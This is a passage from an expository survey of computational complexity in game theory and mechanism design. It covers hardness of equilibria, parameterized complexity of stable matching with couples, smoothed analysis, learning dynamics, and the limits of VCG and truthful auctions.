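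Golowich also proved a similar bound for estimating how well two players can do in the kind of question game that birthday repetition uses. That bound assumed ETH, but its proof requires only that no algorithm can achieve a fixed power saving in distinguishing satisfiable formulas from formulas far from satisfiable. SH also implies this, so the bound should still hold under SH.

### More players

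Deng and colleagues showed that even approximate equilibria with large errors can be hard to find when the number of players is constant. They proved that if some fixed tolerance below 1, such as 0.99, were achievable in polynomial time for every fixed number of players, then every smaller positive tolerance would be too. That would contradict Rubinstein's theorem if PPAD-ETH is true.

The reduction starts with a game G in which an equilibrium with small error is hard to find, and builds a game H with many more players. Each player in H picks a sequence of t strategy profiles of G, one per round. In each round, a profile's score is how well its strategies do in G against the current mixture of profiles. Weight is then removed from the lowest-scoring sequences until a fixed fraction q of the current total is left. A player gets 1 if its sequence never loses any weight, and 0 otherwise, so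 the average payoff is at most q^t. If q is 0.9 and t is 50, this bound is about 0.005.

Every 0.9-approximate equilibrium of H yields an approximate equilibrium of G. If the players of H use mixed strategies that put almost all the weight in some round on profiles with nearly the highest score, that round's mixture gives an approximate equilibrium of G. Otherwise, every round has enough low-scoring profiles to absorb the whole cut, so a player who named the highest-scoring profile in each round would almost certainly keep its full weight and get nearly 1. The average player could then gain about 0.99 by switching, so the players are not in a 0.9-approximate equilibrium.

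H needs many players so that each individual's random choices hardly affect the scores. The number of players does not depend on how many strategies G has, so the payoff table of H has polynomial size. The reduction works even if 90% of the players in H are allowed to gain more than the tolerance by changing strategy.

It is still unclear how many players are needed to make a given tolerance ε hard to achieve. For ε = 0.9 there must be more than ten, because a polynomial-time algorithm guarantees a tolerance of 1 − 1/k for k players. In the reduction, the number of players grows faster than any fixed power of 1/(1 − ε) as ε approaches 1, but the known algorithms imply only that it must grow at least in proportion to 1/(1 − ε).

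## Do few complicated agents or typical inputs make the problem easy?

The hardness results so far concern algorithms that must work on every possible input. A designer has only one market to clear, and it may be much easier to solve than the games in the proofs. Perhaps only a few of its agents have complicated preferences, or perhaps hard inputs are so unusual that real markets never produce them.

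### Keeping the difficulty out of the exponent

Suppose a market has n agents, of whom only k are complicated. With n = 1,000 and k = 10, an algorithm that takes 2^k·n² steps needs about a billion, while one that takes n^k steps needs 10^30. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) in the parameter k if some algorithm solves it in f(k)·n^c steps, where f can be any computable function, however fast it grows, and c is a constant that does not depend on k.

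Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, illustrates the difference with two graph problems. In Vertex Cover, the task is to choose k vertices that include at least one end of every edge. An algorithm can take any uncovered edge, try choosing each of its two ends in turn, and repeat. It makes at most k choices, so there are at most 2^k cases to explore, and Vertex Cover is FPT. Nobody knows a similar method for Clique, where trying every set of k vertices takes about n^k steps.

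Clique is the standard hard problem in this theory. The class W[1] contains the problems that reduce to Clique without letting the parameter grow with n, and a problem is W[1]-hard if Clique reduces to it in the same way. Exchanging edges and non-edges, as in the first section, turns a clique of k vertices into an independent set of k vertices, so Independent Set is W[1]-hard. A set of k vertices is independent exactly when the remaining n − k vertices form a vertex cover. But this translation replaces k with n − k, so the fast algorithm for Vertex Cover doesn't give a fast algorithm for Independent Set.

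Elkind and colleagues reduce the search for a clique of s vertices to a Schelling game with s strategic agents (those willing to move), however large the graph is. Under the usual assumption that Clique has no FPT algorithm (FPT ≠ W[1]), there is therefore no FPT algorithm, parameterized by the number of strategic agents, for deciding whether such a game has an equilibrium.

### Doctors who apply as couples

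Deferred acceptance always finds a stable matching if doctors apply individually. Two doctors who want to live together instead submit a joint ranking of pairs of hospitals. Alvin Roth discovered that a stable matching may then not exist. In *Stable Assignment with Couples*, Marx and Schlotter give a small example with three hospitals that have one place each and two couples, here called Mia and Noah, and Olga and Paul.

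| Couple | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, Noah | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | 3, 1 |
| Olga, Paul | 1, 3 | 2, 1 | 3, 2 |

Neither couple accepts anything else. Every hospital ranks Olga first, then Mia, Noah and Paul. A couple can upset a matching if it prefers another pair of hospitals and each of those hospitals either has a free place or ranks the new doctor above its current one.

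There are only three places, so one couple is always out of work, and it can always displace the other:

| Couple with jobs | How the other couple displaces it |
|---|---|
| Mia at 1, Noah at 2 | Olga takes 1 from Mia, Paul takes the free place at 3 |
| Olga at 1, Paul at 3 | Mia takes the free place at 2, Noah takes 3 from Paul |
| Mia at 2, Noah at 3 | Olga takes 2 from Mia, Paul takes the free place at 1 |
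| Olga at 2, Paul at 1 | Mia takes the free place at 3, Noah takes 1 from Paul |
| Mia at 3, Noah at 1 | Olga takes 3 from Mia, Paul takes the free place at 2 |
| Olga at 3, Paul at 2 | Mia takes the free place at 1, Noah takes 2 from Paul |

Each row leads to the next, and the last leads back to the first. Deferred acceptance works because a hospital gives up a doctor only for one it prefers. Here, when Olga takes Mia's job at hospital 1, Noah resigns from hospital 2, which then has a vacancy and may want a doctor it turned down earlier.

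Even when stable matchings exist, couples can make them differ in how many jobs they fill, which never happens without couples. Marx and Schlotter give an example with one single doctor and one couple in which one stable matching employs all three doctors and another leaves a member of the couple without a job.

Eytan Ronn proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a market with couples has a stable matching. Since couples may be a small minority of the applicants, Marx and Schlotter asked whether the problem is FPT with the number of couples as the parameter. They proved, by a reduction from Clique, that it is W[1]-hard even if every hospital has only one place.

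To find out whether a graph has a clique of k vertices, the reduction builds a market with three kinds of couple:

- k vertex couples, each of which selects a vertex by its choice of hospitals
- one edge couple for each pair of vertex couples, which selects an edge in the same way
- two more couples for each pair of vertex couples, who form a copy of the unstable market above.

If an edge couple selects the edge between vertices 2 and 3, for example, it takes the job of a single doctor, who next tries two hospitals that represent those vertices. In a stable matching, both hospitals reject the doctor only if the two vertex couples have selected these vertices and taken the places. The doctor then goes to their last choice, one of the three hospitals in the unstable market. That hospital prefers the doctor to either couple, so only two places remain in that market. Mia and Noah's counterparts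 can take these places without being displaced by the other couple. A stable matching therefore exists only if the selected vertices form a clique, meaning that every two of them have an edge between them. Conversely, any clique of k vertices gives a stable matching.

The market has k + 3k(k − 1)/2 couples, or 35 for k = 5. This number does not depend on the size of the graph, because a larger graph adds only single doctors and hospitals. An FPT algorithm for markets with few couples would therefore give an FPT algorithm for Clique.

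The difficulty comes from combining couples with stability. If doctors and couples only say which jobs they would accept, and the designer only wants to fill as many jobs as possible, the problem is still NP-complete in general, but Marx and Schlotter found a randomized FPT algorithm. For each couple, the algorithm tries employing both members, one or neither. Ten couples give 59,049 cases, and it solves each one with another FPT method.

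They also considered a designer who already has a stable matching and wants one that fills more jobs. This problem is also W[1]-hard when the number of couples is the only parameter. It becomes FPT if the designer limits how many doctors may change jobs and treats this limit as a second parameter. This doesn't help a designer who has no stable matching to start from.

### How slow must an algorithm for Clique be?

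W[1]-hardness implies that the exponent of n must grow with k, but does not determine how fast. For example, an algorithm for Clique that took n^√k steps would not be FPT, but with 1,000 vertices and k = 25 it would need 10^15 steps, whereas an n^k algorithm would need 10^75.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis used to exclude such an algorithm. Fortnow recalls in Computational Complexity that the hypothesis implied nobody can find a clique of k vertices in an n-vertex graph in F(k)·n^o(k) steps, for any computable function F. De Rezende, Engström and colleagues (2026) still cited a bound of this kind at a conference in the year the hypothesis fell. The hypothesis also implied that finding the largest clique takes 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. That bound is now false, because a 3-SAT formula can express the problem with one variable for each vertex and a few more per vertex to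 count the vertices in the solution.

The bound for small cliques no longer has a proof, but the new 3-SAT algorithms do not refute it. In a graph with 2^20 vertices (about a million), naming a vertex takes 20 bits, so 200 variables can describe k = 10 vertices. For each pair of vertices without an edge, the formula needs 40-literal clauses that forbid choosing both. The new algorithms need clauses of a fixed length. Splitting the long clauses into short ones adds variables for every missing edge, and there may be hundreds of billions of missing edges.

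Molter uses similar encodings to show that many lower bounds that once depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis follow from FPT ≠ W[1] instead. Trying all settings of the 200 variables takes 2^200 steps, which is n^10. If an algorithm for formulas with clauses of any length could divide the exponent by 10, it would take 2^20 steps, which is n. To handle every k in this way, the factor dividing the exponent must keep growing with the number of variables, and it must be possible to compute how many variables a given factor requires. Such an algorithm would make Clique FPT, so it cannot exist if FPT ≠ W[1]. This argument cannot recover the bound that rules out algorithms taking n^o(k) steps for Clique itself, since FPT ≠ W[1] is consistent with an algorithm that takes n^√k steps.

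Stefan Szeider proposed the k × k Clique Hypothesis for that purpose a few days after the refutation. The vertices form a grid with k rows of k vertices, and the task is to find a clique with one vertex from each row. There are k^k, or 2^(k log k), ways to choose the vertices, and the hypothesis is that no algorithm solves the task in 2^o(k log k) steps. The Satisfiability Hypothesis is too weak to imply this. Brunner and colleagues point out that even a 2^O(k)-step algorithm would speed up satisfiability only by a logarithmic factor in the exponent, which the Satisfiability Hypothesis allows.

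Szeider showed that his hypothesis restores the bound of n^o(k) for ordinary Clique. The connection comes from grouping rows. In a 12 × 12 grid, each group of three rows offers 12³ = 1,728 choices. We can build a new graph with a vertex for every choice whose three members are mutually adjacent, and an edge between two vertices from different groups if all six of their members are mutually adjacent. A clique of four vertices in this graph is a solution for the whole grid. Exhaustive search has 1,728⁴ = 12^12 combinations to check in both versions, so an algorithm that solves Clique much faster than exhaustive search would do the same for the grid.

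A different conjecture about Clique was refuted in November 2026. Since the 1980s, the fastest method for large k had been to search for triangles. To find a clique of six vertices, for example, the method treats each pair of adjacent vertices as a single point and joins two points if all four vertices are adjacent to one another. A triangle of points is then a clique of six. Fast matrix multiplication finds triangles among N points in about N^ω steps, where ω is between 2 and 2.4, so finding cliques of size k takes about n^(ωk/3) steps. Jabal Ameli, Mohrin and Nederlof (2026), in *Counting 6-Cliques in O(n^5.97) time and O(log n) space*, report that Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Or Zamir have reduced the exponent to (ω/3 − c)k for some constant c > 0 and all sufficiently large k. Their method uses the same kind of identity as the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. So does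 the algorithm in *Finding Hypercliques Faster Than Brute Force* (2026), which solves a version of the problem where edges join more than two vertices.

The exponent is still proportional to k, so these results do not contradict FPT ≠ W[1]. Brunner and colleagues note that the new clique algorithm improves only a constant in the exponent on k × k instances.

The table shows what each assumption rules out for Clique and for matching with c couples in a market of size N. The bounds for couples follow from Marx and Schlotter's reduction, in which c is about 1.5k², so k is proportional to √c.

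| Assumption | Ruled out for Clique | Ruled out for couples | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | F(k)·n^o(k) | F(c)·N^o(√c) | False |
| k × k Clique Hypothesis | F(k)·n^o(k) | F(c)·N^o(√c) | Open |
| FPT ≠ W[1] | F(k)·n^constant | F(c)·N^constant | Open |

FPT ≠ W[1] is the safer of the two open assumptions because the k × k Clique Hypothesis implies it. It also doesn't involve a particular exponent, unlike all the hypotheses that were refuted in the autumn of 2026.

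### Networks that are almost trees

The shape of the interaction network can help more than having few complicated agents. Suppose 100 agents have three choices each, every agent's payoff depends only on its own choice and those of at most three neighbours, and the network is a tree (connected, with no loops). There are 3^100 profiles, or about 5 × 10^47. An algorithm can find a pure equilibrium by working inward from the tips of the tree. For each agent at a tip, it records the best replies to each choice its neighbour might make. For each agent after that, it records which combinations of that agent's choice and the next agent's choice allow that agent and everyone further out to play best replies. An agent and its neighbours have at most 3⁴ = 81 combinations of choices, so about 8,100 checks are enough for all 100 agents.

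The tree method still works if the network has a few loops. If removing r agents leaves no loops, the algorithm can try every combination of choices for those agents and their neighbours, running the tree method each time. That takes at most 81^r runs, or 531,441 for three agents, so the problem is FPT in r. A reduction from Clique needs a much denser network, because it tests whether the chosen vertices are all adjacent to each other.

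A tree structure is less of a guarantee that mixed equilibria are easy to compute. *Smoothed Complexity of 2-player Nash Equilibria* (Boodaghians, Brakensiek and colleagues, 2020) lists algorithms for some games on trees but also a hardness result for others.

### Games with random payoffs

A game without helpful structure may still be easy to solve if its payoffs are typical. The simplest model of a typical two-player game draws every payoff independently from the same continuous distribution. If each player has n strategies, a given profile is a pure equilibrium with probability 1/n², because each player's strategy is the best of n replies with probability 1/n. There are n² profiles, so the expected number of pure equilibria is 1. As n grows, the probability that at least one exists approaches 1 − 1/e, about 63%. When one exists, a computer can find it by checking every profile.

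Most of the remaining games are also easy. Imre Bárány, Santosh Vempala and Adrian Vetta showed that a large random game almost always has an equilibrium in which each player uses at most two strategies. If each player has 100 strategies, there are about 24.5 million ways to choose two for each player, and finding the probabilities for each choice takes a little algebra. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2007) cites this as a polynomial-time result that inspired a bolder conjecture about games that are only partly random.

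Randomness does not make every problem easy, as planted clique shows. The random hedonic games from the second section are easy only because almost none of them has a Nash-stable partition, so their easiness is of little help to someone who needs one.

### Adding noise to a hard game

Real payoffs fall somewhere between completely random and chosen by an adversary. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proposed a model for such inputs, called smoothed analysis. An adversary picks any input, random noise slightly changes every number in it, and the algorithm has to solve the result. If hard inputs are isolated, the noise will almost certainly move the input away from them.

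Spielman and Teng used this to explain why the simplex method for linear programming is fast in practice, even though it takes exponential time on some inputs. They proved that it takes polynomial time on average when noise is added to the input. The Lemke–Howson algorithm from the fourth section is similar to the simplex method and also runs much faster in practice than in the worst case, so many researchers expected a similar theorem for two-player games.

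Chen, Deng and Teng's hardness theorem for small errors, from the fourth section, implies that adding noise to a game doesn't make the problem easy if the noise shrinks like a power of 1/n. This is because an equilibrium of the noisy game is an approximate equilibrium of the original, with an error about as large as the noise. But they conjectured that noise of a constant size would make the problem easy. The hardness argument doesn't extend to noise of this size, because the sampling algorithm finds approximate equilibria with a constant error in quasi-polynomial time.

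Boodaghians and colleagues refuted the conjecture by proving that, for some constant ε, finding an exact equilibrium remains PPAD-hard after adding independent random noise between −ε and ε to every payoff. The proof uses randomized reductions, so the result assumes that PPAD has no efficient randomized algorithms either.

The proof starts with a hard game and replaces each strategy with very many copies. If a player spreads her choices over 10,000 copies of a strategy, the noise in her opponent's payoffs almost cancels out, while the payoffs of the original game stay the same. But the players might concentrate on a few copies whose payoffs the noise happens to raise. Such an equilibrium would give no information about the original game, and a computer could find it by trying small sets of strategies, as in a purely random game.

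To prevent this, Boodaghians and colleagues add a random zero-sum game, in which one player gains whatever the other loses. A profile that is unusually good for one player is then unusually bad for the other, who will want to change strategy. They prove that even after the noise is added, both players spread their choices widely in every equilibrium. The payoffs of the zero-sum game then average out too, leaving an approximate equilibrium of the original game with an error small enough that finding one is PPAD-hard.

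The result holds even for an algorithm that succeeds on only a vanishing fraction of the noisy versions, so hard games are not isolated. This is consistent with the results on random games, because the two players' payoffs are strongly opposed in the hard games, and independently drawn payoffs almost never are.

The proof covers exact equilibria and those with an error that shrinks like some power of 1/n. It does not cover equilibria in which players ignore gains of, say, 1%. Boodaghians and colleagues also cite an efficient algorithm for games whose equilibria hardly move when the payoffs change. To rely on it, a designer would have to know in advance that the market has this property.

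### What these models leave out of an auction

In a first-price auction with two bidders and 1,000 possible bids each, the payoff table has two million entries. If the bidders know each other's values, those two values and the auction's rules determine every entry. For example, a losing bidder's payoff is always zero. A model with independent payoffs lacks these connections, so the finding that random games have simple equilibria does not carry over to random auctions.

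Independent noise is also a poor model of the uncertainty in an auction. It would give the loser a small random payment that differed for every pair of bids. But a bidder who turns out to value the item at $1 more gains $1 more for every pair of bids where she wins. This change affects half the payoff table at once, and it would not average out when players randomize over many bids. The hardness proof for noisy games therefore does not apply to auctions with uncertain values.

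The couples in Marx and Schlotter's reduction are just as artificial. A vertex couple ranks one pair of hospitals for each vertex of the graph, plus one more, and the hospitals' rankings are tailored to the gadgets. Real couples might rank pairs by distance, and real hospitals might largely agree about who the best doctors are. Two markets with 35 couples each can differ greatly in difficulty because the number of couples doesn't reflect these patterns in the rankings.

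## What does intractability rule out in mechanism design?

A designer usually can't tell in advance whether a market's equilibria will be easy to compute. The classical theorems of mechanism design cover every market, whether those equilibria are easy or hard to compute, but they assume that the designer and the agents can do any computation a mechanism requires. Without that assumption, some of the theorems fail, and others still hold but are of no practical use.

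### Equilibrium as a prediction

Kamal Jain remarked that if your laptop can't find an equilibrium, neither can the market. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou argue in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* that an equilibrium concept must be efficiently computable to be credible as a prediction. Roughgarden traces this kind of criticism back at least to Michael Rabin.

A market is a kind of computation in which agents make offers and respond to one another, so a computer could simulate it. If agents with limited computing power reached an equilibrium of every game in a reasonable number of steps, simulating them would be a fast algorithm for finding equilibria. PPAD-hardness therefore limits the agents themselves, as well as a designer who wants to predict how they will respond to a new rule.

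Real games may be easier than the worst case. Players of some games converge quickly, as Communications of the ACM notes. *The Complexity of Coordination* simulates simple agents on a scale-free network, where a few agents have very many links, and finds that they reach an equilibrium within a reasonable time. Its conclusion that the hardness of Nash equilibria does not diminish their empirical relevance is too strong, because the simulation covers one kind of interaction and the hardness results allow for many easy games. An economist who predicts an equilibrium still needs a reason to think that the particular game is easy.

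Another reply is that agents may stop at an approximate equilibrium. This helps only if they ignore large gains from changing strategy, because no known fast algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium with small error in every two-player game.

### Can agents learn to play an equilibrium?

A third reply is that agents don't need to solve the game because they can learn from experience. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell studied uncoupled learning rules, in which a player knows everyone's current mixed strategy and her own payoffs, but not the other players' payoffs. They proved that for some families of games in which every game has a unique equilibrium, no smooth uncoupled rule steadily converges to the equilibrium in every game. *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (2026) explains the proof for a family of three-player games, but the two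 street vendors from the fourth section are enough to show the idea.

In equilibrium, vendor 1 goes north with probability 2/3 and vendor 2 with probability 1/3. Vendor 1's probability has to make vendor 2 indifferent between the pitches, so it depends only on vendor 2's earnings. If vendor 2 earned 3 instead of 2 when alone in the north, vendor 1's equilibrium probability would be 3/4, and vendor 2's would still be 1/3.

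Vendor 1 does not know which of these games is being played. A rule that stays at the equilibrium in both must therefore leave vendor 1 at 2/3 and also at 3/4 whenever vendor 2 is at 1/3. It must also leave vendor 1 at every probability in between, since each is vendor 1's equilibrium probability in some other possible game. The rule therefore does not correct vendor 1's drift from 2/3 to 0.68. For the same reason, vendor 2's rule does not correct vendor 2's own drift. The matrix that describes how small errors develop then has zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to zero. They cannot all have negative real parts, which steady convergence would require.

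The theorem holds however much computing power the vendors have, but it covers only smooth rules without randomness or memory. *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (2026) studies a rule with some randomness, in which players sometimes keep their current action and otherwise switch to a best reply. It proves that play eventually settles at a pure equilibrium in all but a vanishingly small fraction of the games that have one. However, this may take a long time. Even in congestion games, which always have a pure equilibrium, best replies can take exponentially many moves to reach one.

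Knowing the whole game does not obviously make an equilibrium easier to reach. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) describes a rule that always works, in which the players pick one equilibrium and move straight towards it. Under this rule, if both vendors start in the south, vendor 1's probability of going north rises twice as fast as vendor 2's. This first step gives the line on which the equilibrium lies, and the paper shows that searching that line for an equilibrium takes polynomial time, so computing even one step is as hard as finding an equilibrium.

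They conjecture that the same is true of any rule that converges to an equilibrium in every game, even if it needs exponentially many steps. So far they have proved a weaker result, that if each step were easy to compute, and so was a measure of progress that improved with every step, then every problem in PPAD would belong to PLS, the class of problems that local search can solve. Most researchers doubt that PLS contains all of PPAD.

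Some obstacles do not depend on computing power. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which players choose numbers and an equilibrium only has to withstand small adjustments. In one game, two players with opposite interests each choose three numbers between 0 and 1, and the equilibria form a closed loop and one separate point. No continuous, deterministic rule for updating the players' choices can leave all these equilibria in place and also bring every starting point close to them within a common time limit. For a similar reason, no one can press a rubber disc onto its own rim without tearing it if the rim must stay fixed. This limit does not apply to rules that randomize, jump or aim for one particular equilibrium.

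A designer can rely on no-regret learners to approach the coarse correlated equilibria described in the third section, as *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) notes. However, such learners may be open to exploitation. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) considers two learners and a third player who adapts to them. If fast learning algorithms could hold the third player's average payoff in every three-player game to a benchmark based on coarse correlated equilibria, they would also find approximate equilibria of two-player games in randomized polynomial time. This is impossible if PPAD is hard for randomized algorithms.

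Learning is therefore a reasonable defence of equilibrium in games where simple moves lead to one, but it does not justify predicting a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game.

### What the revelation principle leaves out

The revelation principle seems to let a designer avoid predicting strategic behaviour. For any mechanism with an equilibrium, there is another that produces the same outcomes and in which honest reporting is an equilibrium. *Computational Aspects of Preference Aggregation* (Conitzer, 2006) sets out the short proof, in which the new mechanism collects the agents' preferences and then plays the old equilibrium strategies for them.

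Suppose two bidders in a first-price auction have values drawn evenly from 0 to 10. In equilibrium, each bids half her value. The designer can instead ask for the values, halve them and enter the results as bids. A bidder who values the item at 8 gains nothing by reporting 6, because the mechanism would then bid 3 for her instead of 4, which is her best bid.

Halving is easy, but the designer now has to find the equilibrium for the participants. If finding it is PPAD-hard, as it is for several mechanisms in the fifth section, the revelation principle guarantees that a truthful mechanism exists but doesn't give the designer a practical way to run it.

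Conitzer and Sandholm (2004), in *Computational criticisms of the revelation principle*, go further and argue that a designer can do better with a mechanism that is not truthful. Their example uses the committee problem from the first section, where a company with 150 employees needs a committee of fifteen. A manager gets a utility of 1 from any committee with no two members at odds. She may also have a favourite committee, with or without members at odds, which gives her an extra 3. A mediator gets 2 if some members are at odds, because that gives him work. The manager reports her favourite, if she has one, and the designer wants to maximise total utility without payments or lotteries.

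If a manager names a favourite committee, the best truthful mechanism gives it to her. If she has no favourite, the mechanism must give her a harmonious committee whenever one exists, since otherwise she would find one and falsely name it as her favourite. To run this mechanism, the designer has to solve Independent Set, which is NP-hard.

A second mechanism also gives the manager her favourite committee if she has one, but otherwise gives her any committee that includes two people at odds. The designer can find such a committee quickly. A manager without a favourite can still gain by lying, but now she has to find a harmonious committee herself. If she succeeds, the outcome is the same as under the truthful mechanism, with a total utility of 1. If she fails, the total is 2, because the mediator has work. The designer therefore never does worse than under the truthful mechanism.

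However, the improvement in welfare is tiny. The proof assumes that all the manager's possible preferences are equally likely, and there are more than 10^20 possible favourites, so a manager with no favourite almost never occurs. Conitzer also leaves open whether the result survives if the designer may use payments or lotteries. The example shows that truthful mechanisms are not always best when computation is hard, but it gives no reason to expect large gains from abandoning them.

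Honest reporting can burden the agents too. Halpern points out that with 30 items for sale, a full report of what each bundle is worth contains more than a billion numbers. In *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), Halpern and Rafael Pass show that honesty may stop being an equilibrium if agents' payoffs account for the effort of sending such reports. Agents may also have to work out their own preferences first. A trucking firm, for example, may have to solve several hard routing problems before it knows what a set of deliveries would cost. In *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation*, Larson and Sandholm study agents who must do this work and may do it strategically.

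*Constrained Automated Mechanism Design for Infinite Games of Incomplete Information* (2012) argues that multistage mechanisms can often partly address such criticisms. In an ascending auction, a bidder only has to say whether she is still interested at the current prices, so she never has to value most of the bundles.

### The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism needs the best allocation

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism is the most general method for making honesty a best strategy. It chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value, and each agent pays the amount by which her presence reduces the others' total value. With a single item, this is the second-price auction.

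An agent's utility is her own value plus the others' reported values, minus an amount she can't influence. She therefore wants the allocation that maximizes the total of her real value and the others' reported values. The mechanism picks that allocation if she reports honestly.

In a combinatorial auction, where bidders can bid on bundles of items, choosing this allocation is called winner determination. A reduction from Independent Set shows that it is NP-hard. The reduction turns each edge of a graph into an item, and each vertex into a bidder who will pay $1 for all the edges at that vertex and nothing for less. (A vertex without edges gets an item of its own.) Two bidders can both win only if no edge joins their vertices, so the highest possible total value, in dollars, is the size of the largest independent set. Exchanging edges and non-edges, as in the first section, turns this set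 into a largest clique.

To find the largest clique in the five-vertex graph from the first section, we therefore turn its five non-edges into items:

| Bidder | Wants |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1–4 and 1–5 |
| 2 | 2–4 and 2–5 |
| 3 | 3–5 |
| 4 | 1–4 and 2–4 |
| 5 | 1–5, 2–5 and 3–5 |

Bidders 1, 2 and 3 want different items and can all win, for a total of $3. No four bidders can.

Approximating the best total is also hard. Zuckerman proved that finding a clique within a factor of n^(1−δ) of the largest is NP-hard (see the third section). A graph with n vertices has fewer than n² edges, so with m items, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee much more than 1/√m of the best total unless P equals NP.

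Designers often have algorithms that find good allocations most of the time, but using one can destroy the incentive to bid honestly. Nisan and Ronen (2007), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, give an example with one item, worth $2 million to Alice, $1.7 million to Bob and $1 million to Carol. A faulty algorithm picks the second-highest bidder, who pays the third-highest bid. If everyone bids honestly, Bob wins and pays $1 million. Alice can do better by bidding $1.5 million, because she then comes second, pays $1 million and gains $1 million. Bob would respond by bidding less than Alice, and so on. No bid is best whatever the others do, and even Carol might win.

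A more sensible algorithm can have the same problem. Suppose an auctioneer sells two radio licences by accepting the highest bid first, then the next highest bid that can still be met. Dana bids $10 million for the pair. Ed wants only the first licence and Fay wants only the second, and each values that licence at $9 million. If all three bid honestly, Dana wins and the total value is $10 million, although selling to Ed and Fay would give $18 million.

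Now suppose Ed claims a value of $11 million. The algorithm accepts his bid first, rejects Dana's and accepts Fay's. The others receive $9 million in value, compared with $10 million without Ed, so he pays the $1 million difference and gains $8 million. His lie also corrects the algorithm's mistake. But if Fay's licence were worth only $0.5 million to her, Ed would pay $9.5 million for something worth $9 million. His best report therefore depends on what he expects Fay to bid, although the payments were meant to make such guesses unnecessary.

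### Mechanisms that are both truthful and fast

Computational hardness limits the designer directly by ruling out VCG in large auctions with complicated bids. A faster algorithm might still be combined with the same payments, but Nisan and Ronen proved that, except in cases with exact ties, such an algorithm must always choose the best allocation from a fixed list.

One such algorithm sells everything as a single bundle to the highest bidder. It is fast and keeps the auction truthful. But if only Ed and Fay bid, one of them gets both licences and the other gets nothing, even though the winner has no use for the second.

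Every shortened list causes this kind of problem. Suppose each bidder wants exactly the bundle she would get under some allocation missing from the list. The bidders' wishes don't conflict, but the mechanism can't choose that allocation, so it fails to give some bidder an item that only she wants. Unless P equals NP, every polynomial-time truthful auction with VCG payments must sometimes fail in this way.

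The result is even worse for buyers who want to minimize costs. Suppose a firm wants the cheapest set of network links that connects its offices, and each link has an owner who knows its cost. If a truthful mechanism with VCG payments ever picks a set that is not the cheapest, it must keep making a wrong choice as the costs of all the links outside the cheapest set rise. Otherwise, honesty would not be a best strategy for the owners. The mechanism can therefore pick a set that costs arbitrarily more than the cheapest one.

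These theorems cover VCG payments and a weighted version of them. Other payments can work if each bidder wants only one particular bundle. Daniel Lehmann, Liadan O'Callaghan and Yoav Shoham proposed ranking each bid by its amount divided by the square root of the number of items, and accepting bids in that order where possible. Each winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. Dana scores 10/√2, or about 7.1, and Ed and Fay score 9 each, so Ed and Fay win. A higher bid never turns a winner into a loser, and a winner's own bid doesn't affect the price, so nobody gains by lying. The auction guarantees at least 1/√m of the best total, which is about as much as any fast algorithm can guarantee, so requiring truthfulness barely lowers the worst-case guarantee for these bidders.

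For other problems, requiring a fast mechanism to be truthful greatly reduces the value it can guarantee. Christos Papadimitriou, Michael Schapira and Yaron Singer studied a problem in which a town must choose a fixed number of public projects from a list of m, and residents value each extra project less the more they already have. A fast algorithm guarantees about 63% of the highest possible total value if residents are honest, and VCG achieves 100% if running time doesn't matter. Under a standard complexity assumption, a mechanism that is both fast and truthful can guarantee little more than a 1/√m fraction of that value.

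Nisan and Ronen propose the second-chance mechanism as a way to work within this limit. Each agent reports her values and may also submit an appeal, which reruns the mechanism's algorithm on different inputs. The mechanism compares all the resulting allocations using the original reports and chooses the best. Ed can honestly report $9 million and submit an appeal that reruns the algorithm with a bid of $11 million. The mechanism then finds the allocation worth $18 million and uses it.

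With VCG payments, an agent gains from a lie only if it improves the total value, measured by her real values and the others' reports. She can submit any such lie she thinks of as an appeal, so she has no reason to lie in her report. This is a weaker kind of truthfulness, because with more time she might discover a useful lie that she did not submit. The mechanism leaves part of the search for better allocations to the agents, and if they are honest, the outcome is never worse than what the algorithm found alone.

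### Simple auctions and poor equilibria

A designer who gives up on truthfulness can run a simple auction, such as one that sells each item separately, and hope that its equilibria have high welfare. The usual measure is the price of anarchy, the best possible welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium. For the pure equilibria of the house game in the first section, the price of anarchy is 16/10, or 1.6.

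In 2014 Roughgarden showed that hardness of approximation limits this measure too. Suppose it is NP-hard to tell auctions with a best total of at least 100 from auctions with a best total of at most 10. Suppose also that every equilibrium of some simple auction achieves at least a fifth of the best total. Then an equilibrium is worth at least 20 in the first case and at most 10 in the second, so an equilibrium worth at most 10 would prove that the best total is below 100. If equilibria always exist, are short enough to write down and are easy to check, every "no" answer to an NP-hard question would have a short proof, and NP would equal coNP. Megiddo and Papadimitriou used this argument to show that finding an equilibrium is probably not NP-hard, and Roughgarden applied it to the quality of equilibria.

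A second version of the argument requires no unproved assumption. It counts the bits that bidders would have to exchange when each knows only her own values. A written equilibrium can serve as a proof that the best total welfare is low, because each bidder can check her own part of it. If every such proof must be extremely long, then auctions with short strategies must have poor equilibria. For example, when a bundle is never worth more than its parts are worth separately, separate first-price auctions guarantee at least half of the best total welfare in every equilibrium. Roughgarden's argument implies that no other simple auction can guarantee a larger fixed fraction.

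This limit applies to the designer even if the agents can find an equilibrium instantly, because it depends on how good the equilibria are. The argument holds only for simple mechanisms. It doesn't apply to a VCG auction, where a strategy can be a list of a billion bundle values and checking an equilibrium may require winner determination.

### Markets where no prices work

The designer could also look for prices at which the market clears. Such prices may not exist when goods are indivisible, and Roughgarden and Inbal Talgam-Cohen found that complexity theory can be used to predict their absence.

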